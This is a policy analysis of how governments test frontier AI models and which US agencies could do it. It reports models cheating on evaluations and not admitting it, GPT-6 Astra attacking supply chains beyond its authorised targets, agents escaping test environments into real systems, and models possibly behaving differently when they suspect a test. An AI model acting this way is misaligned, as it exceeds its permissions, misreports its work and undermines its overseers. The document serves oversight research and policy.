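British testers see the same behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it without being prompted. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest rate of the five models. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some attempts. More capable models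 did not cheat consistently more or less often, and the institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of its tests before it publishes a capability result, and it believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. AISI warns that pressure to work fast could make such checks difficult, and a 30-day limit on government review would add to that pressure.

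### High marks on paper and low success in the laboratory

Cheating makes it unclear what a model did. In biology, testers often can't say what a person could do with a model's help, even when they know exactly what the model did. AISI found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and at working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. In the computer-based trial described earlier, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices without it.

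*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in versions without safety classifiers.

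Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

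The other results slightly favour the models. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing the results, estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with AI help making no difference.

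The gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory probably has more than one cause. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Some of the work also depends on technique that is easier to watch than to read about, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

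This trial offers little support for holding back a model in 2025 because of its written scores alone, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build.

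The British government has drawn a more worrying conclusion. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, says that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. Both findings could be true if models help with particular procedures but seldom enable a beginner to complete a whole series of them.

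A release review could hardly produce evidence like this. The laboratory work took 58 days, almost as long as the longest review under Gottheimer's bill, and the results came out six months later, when the companies already had newer models. Governments could instead run such trials regularly on models already on sale to learn which scores on written tests predict success in a laboratory. Reviewers could then make better use of the quick tests that fit into a month.

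### Attacks that nobody asked for

Tests can examine what a model does without being asked, as well as what it can do or help someone do. UK AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a security task with limits on which systems it could attack, inside a simulation that affected no real systems. The institute was looking for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install.

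Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI reworded the task to explicitly allow attacks only on certain named local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

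OpenAI's own test had given the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's launch announcement, which said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

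The two testers' findings may both be correct, because whether a model respects its limits depends on what the limits are, how clearly the instructions state them and what the model could achieve by ignoring them. Astra may well behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in the situation AISI built. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

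AISI measured the 29.2% after switching off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and few customers will set the model a task like this one, so the figure is not the share of customers' sessions in which Astra will attack someone. The institute says its main difficulty is that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. That could have made the figure too low or too high, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test, or attack because it thinks nothing is real. AISI says only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

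The result is a better argument for controls on a model than for a ban on its release. It gives a developer reason to keep its filters on, limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, though AISI warns that even these measures could become less reliable as models improve. It also shows the danger of relying on a single test, since an official who had seen only OpenAI's 0% would have had no reason to ask for more.

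A low rate of misbehaviour could also become harder to interpret. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's faults being fairly obvious and in OpenAI having caught and reported them, because this suggested that the company would notice worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if a later model shows far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot check for this, because the evidence is inside the company's own systems.

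### Accidents before any release

The summer's accidents raise doubts about when to test as well as how. In July, OpenAI agents escaped one of the company's internal cyber tests and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its cyber tests, because a mistake had left another company's test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Help Net Security describes all three incidents as unauthorised activity by systems under test.

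None of the accidents required a public release or a criminal who got hold of a model or defeated its safeguards, and a review in the weeks before launch could have started too late to stop any of them. There may have been many more. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

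Government testers had an accident too, which led UK AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models in late July, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. OpenAI says two of the 19 actions AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them.

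The software developer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters meant to stop them. He has a point, since the accident shows more about what these models may do when almost nothing restrains them than about how they would behave in a product. But testers remove restraints deliberately, so a dangerous model may be under weaker control during testing than at any other time.

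A law that required more tests before release without setting rules for containing them could cause more accidents of this kind. Mathur reports that AISI kept the internet off when it tested the two Astra models on its hardened network. That is safer, but a sealed environment is less like the real world, so a model may more easily detect that it is being tested.

### Moving the review earlier

One response is to review a model before its developer's own staff start using it. Anthropic did this on a small scale with a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use the model. OpenAI accepts part of the reasoning. It says that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs safeguards during development and before deployment, and that these must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

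The median run of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network took almost 43 hours, though, so a one-day review would have ended before most runs did. A longer review is difficult because a model in training has no single finished version. If a company saved a new version every week and officials took 30 days to review each one, the officials would fall further behind with every version. A workable rule would need a clear trigger for review, such as the first time a model can run unsupervised with internet access, or the first time it does much better than its predecessor on a short set of cyber tasks.

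Review before internal use would also slow developers down more than a hold on release, because their researchers couldn't use a new model to help build the next one during the review. People who worry about China's progress therefore have a better objection to this proposal than to a 30-day wait before launch.

A second proposal would apply even earlier, requiring a *safety case* before a large training run. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer states its claims, gives its reasons and supplies evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for gaps.

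A model with a route to the internet can do damage during training, because in reinforcement learning it carries out tasks, often with software tools. Before such a run, a company might claim that the model can't reach outside systems, that staff would notice within an hour if it did, and that they could then shut it down. A reviewer could ask for a drill to test whether staff would notice that quickly. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in, so a realistic drill might well have exposed the slow detection beforehand.

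The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities, but nobody could truthfully complete it for GPT-6 Astra. Before training begins there is no model to test, so the developer has to predict how capable it will become. Such predictions can fail quickly. AISI's forecast for its hardest network was wrong within the year. A safety case for a leading model should therefore rely mainly on containment and monitoring, which a reviewer can inspect before training starts. The safety case would add little if the reviewer just accepted the company's prediction.

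The third proposal puts evaluators inside companies, where they can see a model at any stage. Anthropic already has a team from METR. ITPro describes agreements that OpenAI announced with four organisations in November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

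This access could let evaluators answer questions that they can't answer with a test before release. Depending on the work, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of unreleased models. They could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior during months of ordinary use inside the company, when its inputs contained fewer signs of a test.

But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the scope with them, and it says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Such arrangements can limit what the public learns. OpenAI had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. Brookings' *In AI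 evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Giving evaluators a legal right to publish their findings, or at least to report serious ones to a government agency, would help.

### What changes on release day

Defenders of a release review can answer that release changes the risk greatly, because most people can use a model only after it. A danger too rare for any internal test to reveal can become common once the public has the model. If something goes badly wrong once in every 10 million tasks, a company whose staff and agents start 100,000 tasks a day would see an average of one failure every 100 days. If 100 million customers each started one task a day, there would be about ten failures a day. The comparison is rough, because an agent inside the company may have fewer safeguards and access to more valuable systems, so a single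 failure there could do more damage.

Release also brings in people who want to do harm. The accidents of 2026 happened because models acted beyond their instructions, and nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face or Medicare. A criminal who wants to use a model to rob a hospital usually has to wait until it is on sale, unless he can steal it. Release is therefore a sensible deadline for testing whether safeguards stop misuse, but a late one for testing whether a model stays within its limits. A law that covers both dangers needs at least two checks, the first before the model has access to anything valuable.

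Testing would have to continue after release. Users will try things that testers did not think of, and they have much longer to do it. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in November that tests which put a single request to a model and count refusals can miss how it behaves as a conversation develops. Safeguards are improving, but DSIT reported in December 2025 that AISI had got past those of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which is still short compared with the months a model is on sale.

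New York has started a state programme to test advanced models, but it can work only with what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It therefore cannot test unreleased models, though it could still find faults that appear only in use. Test results published after release are often the first available to the public. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its findings. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the one on sale had stricter safeguards.

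If a later test finds a fault in a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These measures don't work once the weights are public, because monitoring, filters and limits on users all depend on controlling access to the model, as The Decoder notes. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also retrain it.

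Developers can try to build the protection into a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October AISI reported that this method was effective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but that it would not necessarily survive further training by someone who wanted to restore the missing ability. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore include a version they have retrained for harmful work, and the testing has to take place before the model is published.

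## Which government body could do the testing

No American agency has all the legal power, specialists and classified knowledge it would need to test frontier models alone. Joe Biden tried to solve this by dividing the work among several agencies in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. He made the institute at NIST the main contact for AI developers and asked it to test models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. He told the NSA to develop fast, classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. He gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear and radiological weapons, and told it to plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons with the Department of Homeland Security and the institute.

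This suited the companies because they could deal with a civilian office that had no power to punish them, and it suited the agencies because they could keep their secrets. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate the agencies. Its first members included the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

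Much of the arrangement outlasted Biden's presidency. The centre still serves as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and leads unclassified evaluations, according to its NIST mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But the NSA has gained influence because its director now decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409.

The list of dangers has changed more. Biden wanted the institute to check whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other dangerous models. According to the current page, the centre should focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre's researchers have still written about agents that cheat on tests. But it is hard to find an agency with a clear public assignment to look for the kind of behaviour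 that caused the summer's accidents.

Companies also no longer deal mainly with one office. During 2026 they negotiated with the centre, the NSA and several parts of the White House, and Anthropic had to deal with export-control officials as well. Congress could give the lead to any of several bodies. Legal authority, technical staff and money, access to secrets, independence, and willingness to publish all matter in the choice.

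### A centre with $10 million a year

NIST is not a regulator, so the centre has no remedy if a company withholds a model, sends it late or ignores the testers' findings.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. He gave it more work on foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors in Chinese ones, and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre's renaming as CAISSI in autumn 2026 changed much less. Most of the tasks on its current page match the Commerce Department's 2025 statement almost word for word, except that "AI" has become "SI", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

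The centre therefore has to look for faults in American models while helping American companies sell them abroad. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, as it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress decided that one body should not do both and split the commission up. The centre's conflict is milder because it has no regulatory power, but a bad report on an American model would give foreign governments a reason to restrict that model.

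The centre has a small budget. Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The think tank IFP puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, covering two years, from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

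People are the expensive part of testing. A dozen runs of the two Astra models on UK AISI's hardest network would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000 at the median prices given earlier, but the institute and its contractor spent five months building the network. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the progress of AI.

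| Annual funding for the centre | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's allocation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | In force |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Passed by committee |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million | Think tank's estimate |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Proposal |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million | Think tank's estimate |
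| Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | About $100 million | He withdrew an amendment for this sum |

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. That exaggerates the need, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The $84 million estimate is more useful, and it is close to what Britain spends, since AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says the American centre gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

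The White House wants more money for the centre but less for its parent agency, NIST. The administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut NIST by $993 million, FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reported, although Congress has largely ignored similar requests in the past. Neither proposal has taken effect. The government is running on a temporary spending measure that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

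Money would help with recruitment, but the centre also needs a stable leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The same week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such stints could work well for engineers, but a tester who expects to return to an AI company may be reluctant to offend it.

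The centre's independence has weakened during the year. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

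A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and they may be right, particularly after years of flat budgets. But the president has been in open conflict with Anthropic, a leading developer, and has signed an accord with six developers. If his staff softened a finding about a friendly company or made one about Anthropic harsher, outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the centre's reports stay secret.

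The halt on publication is partial. NIST has released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out in mid-June, and the joint study of Kimi K3 in July. It had already published an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the spring. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance for uplift tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). So the centre can still publish methods and criticism of Chinese products, but reports on the models most Americans use are missing.

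### The NSA's two uses for a software flaw

The NSA is the strongest candidate for handling secrets and probably for technical skill, at least on cyberattacks. It knows how foreign hackers work, has secure computers and employs people to break into networks. Its budget and staff numbers are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people it could spare for testing. It has no general power to demand a company's model, though the American AI Security Act would give it that power.

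Its main weakness as a tester is that the agency both helps to protect American military and intelligence networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds an unknown flaw in a popular program, it can tell the maker, who will repair the flaw for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy.

The most damaging known example is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after the agency had lost control of the tool. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Many victims had not yet installed the fix, and an earlier warning from the NSA would have given them more time to do so.

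The government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, discuss the choice. The NSA provides the secretariat. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. This is only partly reassuring, because the agency did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them.

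Testing AI models would make these decisions more frequent. Suppose the NSA tries an unreleased model on real network equipment, and within ten days the model finds 200 serious flaws. The government disclosed 39 through the equities process in all of 2023, so a committee used to that pace would need a much quicker procedure. The NSA would also have a reason to want the model's release delayed, because each flaw stays useful for spying only while nobody else can find it.

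The case for disclosure is also stronger when a model is about to be released. Customers will soon be able to use the model to find many of the same flaws, so the agency would gain only a few weeks of spying by staying silent. A sensible rule would require the NSA to tell software makers about flaws it finds during a review before the model goes on sale, with narrow exceptions that another agency must approve. The framework under the June order may contain such a rule, but its text is secret.

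The same conflict applies to weaknesses in the model itself. An intelligence agency could learn of a jailbreak during a test and keep it to use against foreigners who rely on that model. Even if the NSA never did this, foreign customers might suspect it, which could make American companies less willing to take part in testing.

The NSA has little commercial reason to favour a developer, but it wants to use the products it examines. It also rarely publishes tests of this kind. It does issue public warnings about software flaws, often with CISA, so it could perhaps publish a short statement listing the dangers it had checked for without revealing its methods.

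### Why nuclear tests belong at the Energy Department

The Energy Department builds and maintains American nuclear weapons through laboratories such as Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also controls information about their design. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, such information is generally secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a classified document.

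This makes ordinary testing difficult. If a model wrote an accurate answer about weapon design, the answer might be classified, and no one could lawfully tell a company engineer without a clearance which part was right. Only specialists with the proper clearances can write the questions and mark the answers, so the department has to do the nuclear tests whichever agency leads the rest.

The Department of Energy has some experience testing AI models. Its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the two had built a classifier that told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early trials. The government didn't need to share secrets with the company, because it supplied a list of warning signs and Anthropic trained the classifier on artificial conversations. Los Alamos, one of the department's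 laboratories, also agreed in 2024 to study with OpenAI how models might help people with biological laboratory work. Written questions can't replace this kind of experiment, and few other public bodies have both the scientists and the laboratories to run it.

The department has ample resources in general, but little public money set aside for this work. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give it $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, but that covers everything from warheads to basic physics. Even 0.2% of that, about $108 million, would exceed IFP's estimate of the cost of a fully equipped centre at NIST. Congress could therefore fund a serious testing programme at the department without noticeably enlarging its budget.

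The Department of Energy has no power to compel AI developers, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require them to take part in the department's tests. The department's laboratories also use the companies' products and work with them on scientific projects, which gives the laboratories a reason to protect them. The laboratories publish a great deal of science, but after testing a model for nuclear risks they could say little beyond whether it raised concern.

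### CISA and the White House task force

CISA, which Congress created in 2018, has no mission to break into foreign networks, so it does not share the NSA's conflict. It can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, but its role with private companies is mostly advisory. It has no authority to make an AI developer hand over a model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a budget of about $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026, some 260 times that of the centre at NIST, but very little of it goes to testing AI models. The White House asked to cut CISA's budget by $707 million for 2027, while Senate appropriators proposed raising it by about $77 million, MeriTalk reported. The Senate plan includes at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests of civilian agencies' systems and more than $60 million for hiring, which CISA needs after losing about a third of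 its workforce in 2025.

CISA, which helps defend the country's infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic gave the model to selected companies, according to IFP. The agency would be more useful at the end of a review than at the beginning. Once other testers know what a model can attack, CISA can tell hospitals and water companies which fixes to install first. It already publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, so it is used to being open, unlike the other security agencies.

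The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump put under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in October. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads it with Clayton, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of AP's reporting. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and can ask them for information. The force can also settle disputes between departments, which the centre could never do.

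The White House is much less suited to running tests. It has announced no testing staff, laboratory or budget, and a president can't give it power over private companies that Congress has not granted him. It is also the least independent of the candidates, since the president can dismiss its leaders at will. Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks, which may inform the public, but the White House's refusal to release its testing framework is a discouraging sign.

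| Body | Power over developers | Technical resources | Secrets | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at NIST | None; works by agreement | Skilled but very small | Through other agencies | Staff report informally to the White House | Methods and Chinese models, but few recent results on American ones |
| NSA | Decides which models the June order covers | Large; figures classified | Best on cyberattacks | Wants to use the models it tests | Rare |
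| Energy Department | Controls nuclear weapons information | National laboratories; no published AI testing budget | Best on nuclear weapons | Works with developers on research | Science, but not weapons results |
| CISA | None | Large budget, little of it for testing models | Some | No spying mission | Regular warnings about flaws |
| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | None announced | Wide access through Clayton | Answers directly to the president | No test results |

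### Proposals to share the work

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would put NIST at the centre of a larger system. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point plan she published on 7 October. NIST would write standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and government and private testers would check the models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Models that have dangerous abilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would face closer review.

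A committee aide said that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This split matches each group's current skills. The private testers METR and Apollo Research have spent years studying deception and loss of control, which don't require weapons expertise.

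The plan has no legislative text, and the aide said the penalties were still undecided. NIST would have to write binding rules, which would change its relationship with companies that now cooperate voluntarily. Cantwell was not part of the talks on the bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, but she could return as the committee's chair in January, which would give her plan a much better chance of becoming a bill.

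Cantwell has some Republican support for the testing part. On 13 October she and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They asked that the centre get enough money and expertise to keep pace with new models. They also wanted the centre, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified private testers adding to the government's work. The administration could do much of this without a new law, by moving money and lending staff between agencies.

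A narrower bill, S. 3952, would establish the centre in law and require it to develop voluntary testing standards. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it, and Cantwell is a co-sponsor. Jay Obernolte has a similar bill in the House, H.R. 9363, which the science committee approved unanimously in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026; FedScoop). A statute would prevent a president from having the Commerce Secretary close the centre, and might make it easier to recruit people who want secure jobs.

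Writing the centre's name into law would not by itself protect its findings. News accounts of the two bills mention neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish results. Either would do more for the centre's independence than naming it in law. A duty to publish could let the centre withhold classified details and the developer's secrets but still require it to report what it tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems.

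The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to choose the outside assessors of the NSA's benchmark from the federally funded research centres the department already pays. Those centres' agreements restrict their work for anyone else. NIST has a similar relationship with MITRE, which runs several such centres and is helping NIST set up AI centres, so civilian agencies could use the same kind of help.

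These centres would be independent of the developers but not fully independent of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. That department would choose the assessors and pay for them. One centre the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long worked mainly for the NSA. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a different department choose the assessors, or by having the assessors report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified findings.

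Gottheimer's objection that private testers lack clearances and capacity applies less to these centres than to companies and small non-profits. His point about capacity also applies to the government, whose centre has only $10 million and so has little capacity itself. Scale AI built the DualChem test under a research agreement with the centre, but Max Fenkell, the company's policy head, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This is a practical compromise, because private firms can build and run many tests without deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

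### Britain's institute and the White House

UK AISI is the best example of what a well-funded centre can do without legal powers. It has roughly eight times the American centre's budget and publishes detailed results, including embarrassing ones about its own accidents. It gets secret information from Britain's intelligence services through the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers could restrain it because it is part of a government department, but Britain has no large AI developer for it to protect.

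Its weakness is access. The September request that OpenAI and Anthropic let US officials test new models first came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" and that Washington wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

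Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is consistent with the official's account, because the Americans may have finished testing Astra first. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, and no British law required it to. A British statute could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it would give the institute little power over a model available only to American organisations.

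The request may also deprive the United States of useful information. British testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies then fixed, and the American centre is too small to replace those testers. If the two governments tested at the same time, defenders in both countries would have more of the short period before rivals catch up.

### The EU can restrict a model after it arrives

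The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

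Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and hire independent experts to evaluate the model. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

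But a developer does not need the office's approval before release. The office can evaluate a model when the documents it requested are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send it a safety report around the time they put a model on the market. The office may therefore learn of a danger in time to limit it, but it could be too late if the model is open-weight.

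The arrangement does not hold up every release, and it gives companies a written law to rely on. It is weaker at handling secret information, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the office depends on their intelligence services. The Commission also promotes European technology and negotiates trade with Washington, so an order against a leading American model would immediately become a diplomatic matter. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them or to publish what it finds.

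### China's review before launch

China comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers the main chatbots. The company assesses its own service, and provincial and national officials of the Cyberspace Administration review the filing and test the model before the public can use it.

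The tests concentrate on what a model says. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. American reviewers have no such clear passing scores, but a chatbot could meet them and still be very good at breaking into networks.

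Chinese officials have begun to address such dangers elsewhere. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and sets no conditions for a launch. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed the filing process but not their test results, and it answers to the Communist Party, so nobody independent can check its decisions.

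The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not offer a service to the Chinese public. A company can therefore build an agent and run it on its own systems, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, before filing anything.
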